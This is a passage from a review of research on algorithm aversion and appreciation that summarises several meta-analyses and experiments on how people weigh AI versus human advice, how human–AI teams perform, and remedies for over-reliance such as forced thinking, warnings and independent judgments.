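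The 16-point gap between low and high quality is as large as the largest label effect that Logg and colleagues found. An assumption that an "algorithm" is a better adviser than "another participant" could therefore explain all of algorithm appreciation. The same kind of inference would produce aversion if people assumed that a "doctor" was better than an "algorithm".

The comparison is limited because the low, neutral and high figures come partly from different experiments, which also varied in other ways. Low and neutral descriptions produced similar reliance, so most of the difference comes from advisers described as good. A statistical correction for possibly missing studies lowers the figures to 29%, 36% and 41%, and the gap between low and high to 12 points. The results also vary so much that the true average weight in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.71.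 A weight of 0.45 for an algorithm in one experiment and 0.55 for a human in another is therefore not evidence for or against algorithm aversion.

Stating the accuracy of both sources should remove much of this inference. In the medical experiments, people responded strongly when the AI was more accurate, but they still had a preference when the two were equally accurate. By contrast, in an experiment by Germann and Merkle (2023), cited by Antoniou, participants had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as a financial intermediary and mainly considered the returns. It may be easier for investors to believe that an average return applies to them than for patients to believe the same of an average success rate.

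Having to choose between sources does not by itself make people averse to algorithms. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose whose advice to see about the weight in the photograph, 39 (75%) picked the algorithm over another participant. The choice matters more when the alternative is one's own judgment, as in the airline task.

Payment for accuracy could matter because people who reject an algorithm's advice out of dislike may earn less, whereas they lose nothing by preferring a human doctor in a hypothetical choice. But Longoni and colleagues found resistance in real choices too, and the prizes in Logg and colleagues' experiments were often only entries in a $10 raffle. None of these experiments varied payment while holding the rest of the design fixed, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the stakes and how much from the human adviser, who was a stranger in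 Logg and colleagues' experiments and a doctor in Longoni and colleagues'.

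## What the meta-analyses of aversion and appreciation show

No single experiment varies the human adviser, the stakes and the task together, but meta-analysts can compare hundreds of experiments that differ in these ways. Three large meta-analyses from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people on average respond slightly worse to an AI than to a human, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in each. But the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

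### A small average and a very wide range

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. Each effect compares responses to an AI with responses to a human in the same role, and a negative number means people favoured the human. The average was d = −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who dealt with the human would respond more favourably than the average person who dealt with the AI, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

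The team posted its data and analysis in an online repository, so anyone can work out the prediction interval. It depends on the average (−0.211), the standard error of that average (0.038) and the variance of the true effects (0.249). A new experiment's true effect is uncertain because the average is only an estimate and because true effects differ, so the two variances add up:

0.249 + 0.038² = 0.249 + 0.0015 ≈ 0.251

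The square root is 0.501. With this many studies, a 95% interval extends 1.97 times that distance on each side:

−0.211 ± 1.97 × 0.501 = −1.20 to 0.78

The next similar experiment could therefore find very strong aversion or strong appreciation. More research of the same kind would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all of its width comes from differences between the true effects. Even with a standard error of zero, it would run from −1.19 to 0.77.

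If the true effects are normally distributed, about a third of them favour the AI, and about a fifth favour it by more than 0.2. Their standard deviation is about 0.50, so zero lies 0.42 standard deviations above the average (0.211 ÷ 0.50), and 34% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The share favouring the AI could be larger if a few cases of extreme aversion pull the average down.

More than half of the variance (0.14 of the 0.25) is between effects within the same article, so a single team can get quite different results by changing the task or the question it asks participants.

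### Who the human is and how good the AI is

Zehnle and colleagues coded what each experiment compared.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| AI against a human expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| AI against a human non-expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| AI worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| AI as good as the human | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI better than the human | 35 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| AI with extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
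| AI with limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 (not significant) |

The contrast between experts and non-experts (p = 0.012) fits the idea that people's preferences depend heavily on which human they compare the algorithm with. It also means the overall average partly reflects what researchers chose to study. About 81% of the effects involve an expert, and if half did, the average would be about −0.13.

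This contrast is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the human's expertise, because experiments with experts may also differ in subject, participants and outcome measures. Zehnle and colleagues also examined about 20 characteristics one at a time, so we would expect about one to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Algorithm aversion, by definition, requires the algorithm to be at least as good as the human, so the figures for performance matter more. Only 137 of the 440 effects (31%) come from comparisons coded as meeting this condition, and for 275 the coders recorded no relative performance. The best single estimate of aversion in the strict sense is −0.23, the average when the two were equally good. This effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly −0.35 to −0.11). When the AI was better, the average did not differ significantly from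 zero. That still suggests some reluctance, because people who cared only about performance would clearly favour the better AI.

People also responded less negatively to an AI with limited autonomy than to one with extensive autonomy (p < 0.001). This fits Longoni and colleagues' finding that patients showed no reluctance towards a medical AI when a human oversaw its decisions. Responses differed little between objective and subjective tasks (−0.19 and −0.26, p = 0.37), although Castelo and colleagues had proposed task objectivity as the explanation for the conflicting results.

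### Has aversion declined?

The average effect was −0.42 between 2015 and 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. The difference of 0.30 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. People may have got used to AI, but the difference alone doesn't establish that.

But the experiments also changed over the years. Researchers moved on to new products, tasks and questions, and 300 of the 440 effects come from the latest period. The decline is clearest for what Zehnle and colleagues call cognitive responses, whose average went from −0.31 to 0.02. The average for behavioural responses went from −0.32 to −0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The behavioural category also seems to include intentions, since it contains 131 effects but the team coded only 67 as actual behaviour.

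Repeating an old experiment with new participants would be a better test. When Jung and Seiter repeated the airline forecasting task in 2021, people who had seen the model's errors avoided it at least as much as in the original study. This replication covers only one task and measures reactions to errors more than general attitudes to algorithms, but it shows no sign of a decline in aversion.

### Do realistic experiments find less aversion?

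The analysis in Zehnle and colleagues' repository gives little support to the claim on its front page that effects get smaller as experiments become more realistic. If the claim is true, aversion might be largely a product of artificial studies.

| Feature of the experiment | Effect sizes with it | Average with it | Average without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field setting | 21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
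| Real payoffs for participants' answers | 52 | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Actual behaviour as the outcome | 67 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Richer presentation than text alone | 43 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

None of the four differences is significant, and two go in the wrong direction. The only significant difference between designs is whether the same participants responded to both the human and the AI. When they did, the average was −0.38, compared with −0.19 when each person encountered only one (p = 0.04). Either design could be more realistic, depending on the setting. Customers usually deal with whichever agent they get, but patients who can choose between a doctor and an app see both options.

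The comparisons do not refute the claim either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between actual behaviour and other outcomes runs from about −0.07 to 0.25. If the difference were at the upper end, the average aversion would disappear when experiments measured actual behaviour. There are too few realistic experiments to tell whether the claim is true.

### Capability and personalisation

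To explain the variation, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that people prefer an AI only if it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. They tested this theory on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that the experiments covered 93 decision contexts, and that coders rated how capable AI seemed in each and how much personalisation it required. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. Predicting a product's sales counts as a task where AI is more capable and personalisation is unnecessary. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films are tasks that AI does well but that people consider personal. Running an experiment with human participants is impersonal, but AI has not yet been shown to do it well.

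People preferred the AI where it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37), and preferred the human in the other contexts (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports three checks on this result. The researchers separately split the contexts at the median ratings, removed eight outliers, and dropped studies that scored below the median for quality. They judged quality by whether a study reported a power analysis, preregistration, excluded participants and an attention check.

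| AI more capable? | Personalisation needed? | Split at the medians | Without outliers | Without low-quality studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| No | Yes | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| No | No | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

The pattern holds in all three checks, and every average differs significantly from zero. The quality check removed more than two-thirds of the effects in the appreciation group, leaving 33 from 19 samples, but the group's average barely changed.

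The theory predicts individual results less well. Without the outliers, true effects in the appreciation group have a standard deviation of 0.31 around their average of 0.27, so about one in five would still favour the human. Qin and colleagues report an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 for this group. A 95% interval, like the one for Zehnle and colleagues' data, would run from roughly −0.36 to 0.90. By a rough calculation from the supplement's figures, the four groups account for a little over a third of the variance in true effects, which is a lot for two ratings but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that they do not claim these are the only two dimensions that matter.

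If people prefer whichever adviser seems better at the task, they are choosing sensibly, and "aversion" is a misleadingSname for that choice when the AI seems worse. The capability ratings also came from coders rather than from the people in the experiments. Some of the experiments were run in the early 2000s, when participants may have had a much lower opinion of computers than coders do now. And coders who would themselves prefer a human for some task may rate AI as less capable at it, which would make the theory seem better supported than it is.

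The personalisation rating is more informative because it identifies contexts where people prefer a human even though AI seems more capable. But once the outliers are removed, the evidence for these contexts comes from only 27 effect sizes in 14 samples.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether other ways of sorting the contexts would work as well. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each context involved, on scales from 1 to 6. None of the combinations that included these ratings significantly predicted appreciation, so not every way of sorting the contexts produces the result. For example, when contexts were sorted by capability and emotion, the high-capability ones averaged 0.07 if unemotional and 0.18 if emotional, neither significantly different from zero.

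The supplement's breakdowns cover 414 effect sizes and 37,842 participants. The published summary reports 82,078 participants, more than twice as many, and the supplement does not explain the difference.

### Why the totals differ

The two meta-analyses find similar average effects and differ mainly in how they divide the data. Zehnle and colleagues report a small overall aversion (−0.21), while Qin and colleagues report moderate aversion in most contexts and appreciation in the rest. If we weight Qin and colleagues' four groups by their number of effect sizes, the overall average is about −0.23 without the outliers, or −0.28 with the outliers and the median cut-offs.

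*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combines 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. The average correlation is −0.127, which converts to a standardised mean difference of d = −0.26. The average for algorithms alone converts to d = −0.21. The three teams searched much of the same literature and probably included many of the same experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

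Gelbrich and colleagues' breakdown by type of response shows how much an average depends on what researchers measure. The last column converts their correlations to d.

| Customers' response | Effect sizes | Correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the agent seems | 60 | −0.380 | −0.82 |
| How warm it seems | 66 | −0.227 | −0.47 |
| How competent it seems | 88 | −0.135 | −0.27 |
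| Attitude to the agent, such as trust | 154 | −0.193 | −0.39 |
| Attitude to the firm | 272 | −0.074 | −0.15 |
| Intentions towards the agent | 42 | −0.217 | −0.44 |
| Intentions towards the firm | 169 | −0.120 | −0.24 |
| Behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it | 51 | −0.021 | −0.04 |
| Behaviour towards the firm, such as buying | 24 | −0.014 | −0.03 |
| Customers' other behaviour | 17 | −0.038 | −0.08 |

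The largest effects show that people find machines less humanlike and less warm than humans, which is hardly a bias. None of the behavioural averages differs significantly from zero. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers treat automated agents like people when choosing them or buying from them. They count an agent as equivalent to a human if the correlation is −0.1 or higher. For behaviour towards the agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.07, so equivalence is likely but not certain.

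A different synthesis suggests the reverse. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates decision-makers, who must accept or reject advice, from bystanders, who only evaluate content. Decision-makers preferred human advice, though less strongly when the decision had little personal relevance. Bystanders showed no significant preference. The two findings can both be right if people hesitate to accept an AI's advice about their own health but are willing to buy a coffee from a robot. They may also differ because experimenters can study acceptance of advice by asking about intentions, which were much more negative than behaviour in Gelbrich and colleagues' data.

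In hiring and personnel management, people often respond to an algorithm that makes decisions about them. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 365 effect sizes from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness, trust and the organisation's attractiveness as an employer. A job applicant who objects to such a decision isn't choosing between two advisers, so these results are little evidence of how a recruiter would use the same algorithm's advice.

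Counting results can make aversion look stronger than averaging them does, because a count gives a tiny preference for the human the same weight as a large one. Kaufmann, Chacon and colleagues (2023), in *Task-specific algorithm advice acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies with 89,751 participants and found aversion in 75% of 122 tasks. If true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average of only −0.34 would put 75% of them below zero, and Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.21 would put 66% below zero.

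Findings on robots also differ between the meta-analyses. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was more pronounced for physical robots than for algorithms. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, robots had the lowest average of any type of AI (−0.83), though from only 13 effects. Gelbrich and colleagues, who had 264 effects for robots, also found more negative responses to them than to chatbots and algorithms as a group. Overall, the evidence is against a general preference for robots, but people may still favour them for the impersonal tasks in Qin and colleagues' appreciation group.

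### Tests for missing studies

Publication bias could distort all of these averages. Egger's test, a common check for it, uses regression to test whether small, imprecise studies report systematically different effects from large ones. PET-PEESE uses a similar regression and can also estimate the effect expected from a perfectly precise study.

Qin and colleagues' supplement contains separate tests for the three groups in which people preferred humans.

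| Group | Egger's test | Published compared with unpublished effects | PET test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalisation needed | p = 0.10 | 0.82 more favourable to AI (p < 0.001) | p = 0.06 |
| AI less capable, personalisation needed | p = 0.002 | 0.83 less favourable to AI (p = 0.002) | p = 0.04 |
| AI less capable, personalisation not needed | p = 0.055 | 0.59 more favourable to AI (p = 0.14) | p = 0.26 |

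Published studies showed less aversion than unpublished ones in the first group but more in the second, so these results don't point to one simple bias. In the second group, the positive coefficients mean that imprecise studies reported weaker aversion than precise ones, the opposite of what we would expect if journals had favoured strong aversion. Qin and colleagues conclude that publication bias may exist in this group but that the missing results do not look like suppressed null findings. The PET-PEESE coefficients they report (1.88 and 4.90 in this group) are far too large to be corrected averages and must be slopes, so the tests do not show what the average would be without bias.

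Gelbrich and colleagues searched for unpublished dissertations and preprints and asked researchers for unpublished work. About 9% of their effects come from unpublished sources. They found no sign of bias in funnel plots, which plot each effect against its precision, and precision did not significantly predict effect size (p = 0.214). They calculated the fail-safe N, the number of missing null results that would make the average nonsignificant. With 943 effects, this number can be large even if bias has seriously exaggerated the average, so the check is not very informative.

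*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a broader meta-analysis of how people respond to artificial agents and to other people, used funnel plots and a version of Egger's test to check for publication bias and reports minimal risk. It applied these tests only to types of response with at least ten studies. Zehnle and colleagues also tested for publication bias, but the printed output in their repository omits the results.

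High heterogeneity makes reassuring results like these less convincing. The studies in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis had an average of about 440 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size would have a standard error of about 0.1, while the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. Real differences between experiments therefore account for about 96% of the variance in results. These differences can easily hide a pattern caused by missing studies, or create one without any publication bias. For example, if researchers studied robots in small laboratory experiments and simple algorithms in large online surveys, small studies would show more aversion even if every result were published.

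Researchers can also publish a significant result in either direction, since both aversion and appreciation make a good paper. Suppose true effects vary as in Zehnle and colleagues' data, every study has 440 participants, and journals reject all nonsignificant results. About 27% of results would go unpublished, and the average of the rest would be −0.28 instead of −0.21, an exaggeration of about a third. Tests that compare small and large studies could not detect this bias, because all the studies are the same size. The missing results would leave a gap in the middle of the funnel plot rather than on one side.

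The example assumes that we know how much the true effects vary, but publication bias can distort that figure too. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) explains that bias can itself produce heterogeneity when studies differ in size. Missing results may therefore partly explain the variance of 0.25 and the resulting estimate that a third of true effects favour the AI. The same article explains that corrections for bias do not all estimate the same average. PET-PEESE estimates the average for all studies, while p-curve and p-uniform, which are based on the p-values of significant results, estimate it only for studies with such results. When true effects vary, these averages should differ even if every method works perfectly.

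### A base rate from replications

Replications avoid some of these problems because researchers can commit to publishing the result whatever it is. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister et al., 2024) reports replications of 26 social science experiments published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018, all of which had originally recruited participants on Mechanical Turk. Fourteen replications (54%) produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the new effects were on average 45% as large as the originals.

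Social scientists traded in a market on which of 41 experiments would replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues then repeated the 12 that traders considered most likely to replicate, the 12 they considered least likely, and two chosen at random. Ten of the 12 considered most likely to replicate did so, compared with four of the 12 considered least likely.

Zehnle and colleagues drew 58% of their effects from online samples, so this is a reasonable base rate for a new online experiment on aversion or appreciation. If one reports d = 0.40 and nobody has replicated it, a sensible first guess for the true effect is around 0.2. Halving the pooled average of −0.21 would be too harsh, because a meta-analysis also includes nonsignificant and secondary results, which have gone through less selection.

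The best-known findings have replicated more often than this base rate. Independent teams have replicated both the drop in use after people see a model's results and the rise in use when people can adjust its forecasts, though another team only partly confirmed the rise. But famous results are more likely to attract replications, so we can't infer from them how often the hundreds of less famous effects in the meta-analyses would replicate.

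### Little real behaviour and few language models

Most of the pooled experiments asked people what they thought, felt or intended. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, only 67 effects (15%) measure behaviour. Participants had a real payoff at stake in 52 of all the effects (12%), so at most 12% measure behaviour with a real payoff. In Gelbrich and colleagues' data, 92 of the 943 effects measure behaviour, and about 70% of the studies used imagined scenarios rather than real interactions.

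Studies of language models are even scarcer. The articles Qin and colleagues included end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and none of the titles mentions a language model. The latest studies in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2023, and Gelbrich and colleagues stopped searching in June 2023. Nearly all of the evidence is therefore about robots, statistical models, older chatbots and hypothetical products. People who now use a chatbot every day may trust AI more than these participants did, or may have learned more about its mistakes.

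The pooled effects also compare reactions to a human and an AI without recording whether each person's preference led to a better decision.

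## Human–AI performance and the remedies for over-reliance

Whether people trust an AI doesn't determine how well they decide with its help. To measure how much reliance errors harm decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with an AI to those the people and the AI would each make alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that made both comparisons. On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

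### Losing to the better partner

The 106 experiments appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023 and contributed 370 effect sizes. In the table, a negative number means people with an AI did worse than the comparison.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Average g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| With the better of people or AI alone | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
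| The same, for decisions | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| The same, for creating content | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| The same, where people were better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

Outperforming people who work alone is an easy standard to meet. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people can meet it by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. The AI alone performed better in two-thirds of these comparisons.

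The average of 0.64 may also be too high. Egger's test showed signs of publication bias in favour of gains over people alone (p = 0.002), and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for it. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better partner (p = 0.44). Journals would also be more likely to favour gains than losses, so publication bias probably did not create the negative average in that comparison.

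As in the research on aversion, the average effect doesn't reliably predict the result in any one case. In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues report the variance of the true effects as 1.19, which implies a 95% prediction interval from about −2.4 to 1.9. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). The average effect also rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, though the 2023 figure does not differ significantly from zero.

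The clearest result is the split by whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

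Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but a general habit of sticking to one's own answer could also produce part of the pattern. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, and such a habit does the most harm when the AI is better at the task. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so more tasks probably now fall in the group where human involvement lowered accuracy.

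### Why both kinds of error can produce the same loss

On a question with two possible answers, accuracy with an AI depends on the AI's own accuracy and on what people do with its advice:

accuracy with the AI = accuracy of the AI alone − right advice rejected + wrong advice overridden

Each of the four terms is a share of all cases. Suppose three groups each judge 1,000 hotel reviews with help from an AI that is right on 730 and wrong on 270. All three get 690 right, as in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, but they reach that total in different ways.

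| Group | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always follows the AI | 40 | 0 | 270 | 690 |
| Overrides it sometimes | 100 | 60 | 210 | 690 |
| Overrides it often | 230 | 190 | 80 | 690 |

Each group would have scored 730 by following all the advice, so each rejected too much right advice. Each also accepted wrong advice, and the first group accepted all of it. A study that tested only wrong advice would therefore report severe over-reliance in that group. The third group rejected nearly a third of the right advice, which would be reported as under-reliance if the study tested only right advice.

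Designers therefore cannot tell from the average of −0.23 whether to encourage more reliance or less. If people in the third group trusted the AI more, they could match its accuracy, but to beat it they would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong. Where people alone outperform the AI, however, a loss means that they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

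### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the negative average partly reflects how researchers ran the experiments. They recoded all 74 studies and found that participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Only ten studies told participants the right answers, and without that feedback people have little chance to learn when to doubt the AI.

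| Studies | Effect sizes | Average g against the better partner (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across all the studies, the data were 2.4 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it made none, which is weak evidence. Among studies with explanations, the data were 21 times as likely, which is strong evidence. The estimated difference in those studies was 0.60, with a credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0 to 0.94.

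The strong result is based on only 24 effect sizes. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. Two papers supplied at least 48 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. The last two rows of the table add up to 172 effect sizes with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues, whose coding the reanalysis used, list 142.

More importantly, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks that suited people better. Feedback was still associated with better results when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies one at a time, but this does not rule out the combined effect of several differences. They acknowledge that only experiments can settle whether feedback improves results.

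However, most of the studies reported only an average over all cases, including the first few, before anyone had learned anything, which could hide part of the benefit. In three datasets that recorded each decision, people gradually learned to agree more with a better AI, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

Feedback would often be hard to provide in real oversight. A radiologist may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until months later, and a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. An organisation could still train overseers on old cases with known outcomes, although these experiments do not show how long the benefit would last.

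### Deciding first and other forced thinking

If people accept wrong advice because they don't stop to think, a system could make them pause before deciding. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, with 199 people on Mechanical Turk.

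Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence rating. In the forced-thinking conditions, participants had to either decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

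The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (a quarter) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when people saw it immediately. Forcing people to think recovered 19 of those points (d = 0.66) and reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%.

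But overall accuracy hardly changed, although the researchers had predicted an improvement, probably because people made less use of right advice. The loss of about five points in the last row is imprecise and could be due to chance. If it is real, and people behave the same way at other error rates, forced thinking would raise overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. If the AI is wrong in one case in 20, forced thinking would lower accuracy by nearly four points. Forced thinking could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

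People did not seem to mind forced thinking much. They rated the system as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more mentally demanding, and the differences in trust and willingness to use it were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off, because people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. That correlation doesn't show that a system has to be unpleasant to be effective.

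Buçinca and colleagues also report that forced thinking helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. When the advice was wrong, the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among these people. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount (21 and 17 points) at just identifying the right ingredient.

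The three measures did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show which works best. The researchers also tested three other designs that they do not report, so selective reporting is possible. They cite earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after deciding alone, and in another, simply delaying the recommendation helped. These experiments support the general idea but do not directly replicate the meal experiment.

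### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations were supposed to let people see when an AI's reasoning had gone wrong, but whether they do probably depends on how easily people can check them. If a system says a scan shows a fracture and marks the spot, a doctor can look there to check. A list of the factors behind a prediction may only make a wrong answer look well reasoned. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer.

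In the meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how human–AI teams performed compared with the better partner working alone. The average effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Displaying the AI's confidence looked slightly more promising (−0.12 with it and −0.29 without), but that difference was not significant either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays.

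Individual explanations can help or do harm even when their average effect is near zero. Ziadeh and Knoche found conflicting results in their survey. Counterfactual explanations, which show evidence against a recommendation, led people to spend more time considering it in some studies but only added mental work in another. Documents describing a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others. These studies differed in their tasks and users, so they don't show which feature of an explanation caused the different results.

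Even an explanation that people can check may not help if they don't look at it. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen what was missing. But people who saw the advice immediately got only 8% of these questions right. Every AI condition included the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without it. Adding a confidence rating made no significant difference.

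The coloured accuracy ratings that helped doctors in the ChatGPT trial were based on three models, so they served as a kind of second opinion. An AI's confidence in its own answer adds less, particularly when that confidence is high and the answer is wrong.

### Warnings and practice with known errors

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on hiring, tested this with 93 people, about 90% of them full-time students. Each chose five of ten applicants for two jobs, using a dashboard that rated their suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

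One group read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with eight in the control group (d = 0.67). For the second job, the warned group spent longer on transcripts of the applicants' interviews with a chatbot. But most other measures of checking did not differ significantly between the groups. For the first job, the warned group even spent less total time on the pages beyond the opening screen (about 231 seconds, compared with 310).

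The warning did not significantly improve participants' choices. For the first job, those who were warned picked on average 4.39 of the five best applicants, compared with 4.10 in the control group. For the second job, the averages were 4.39 and 4.46. Yet the warned participants rated their decisions more highly (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). A warning may therefore raise overseers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

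The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With about 30 people in each group, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Most participants also chose well without any warning, which left little room for improvement. A third group read that data-protection law made them responsible for checking, but did no better than the control group. Mosier and colleagues found much the same when they made professional pilots accountable.

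People who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49. But the warned group opened more pages without choosing significantly better, so the correlation may exist because conscientious people both check more and choose better. An organisation could not tell from the number of pages its overseers open whether they catch errors.

Skitka's crew experiment is more encouraging. Explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors, though not their omission errors. Her explanation described how people go wrong, whereas the hiring warning was mainly about the system's possible errors. That difference may explain why only her explanation helped, but the tasks differed too much to tell.

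Experiencing errors may have more effect than reading about them. According to *Check the box!*, people in earlier process-control experiments who had experienced system errors during training later relied less on the system and checked it more. The paper recommends planting errors in working systems and pointing them out when users miss them. The hiring experiment did not test this, and relying less is an improvement only if the advice people reject is mostly wrong. The original aversion experiments show that people may reject a better model after seeing it err. A fair test would measure both whether people catch more errors after such training and whether they reject more good advice.

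### Less aggregated information

A single score can hide the reasons for a recommendation, so another proposal is to show people the score's components. The hiring experiment also tested this, showing half of the participants one overall percentage for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

The separate ratings made little difference to how well people chose. People who saw them picked, on average, 4.28 of the five best applicants for the first job and 4.43 for the second, compared with 4.17 and 4.26 for people who saw one score. Neither difference was significant, though the data are compatible with a benefit of almost half an applicant. People with the separate ratings spent longer on the opening screen (181 seconds against 106 for the first job) but did no more checking elsewhere.

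*Check the box!* nevertheless advises companies to avoid highly aggregated scores. The results do not support that advice. Both groups could open the same detailed pages, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that give users only a single score.

### Independent judgments with a tiebreaker

All these remedies leave people to decide whether to accept the AI's advice. Another approach is to withhold it. In the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

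On questions with two answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

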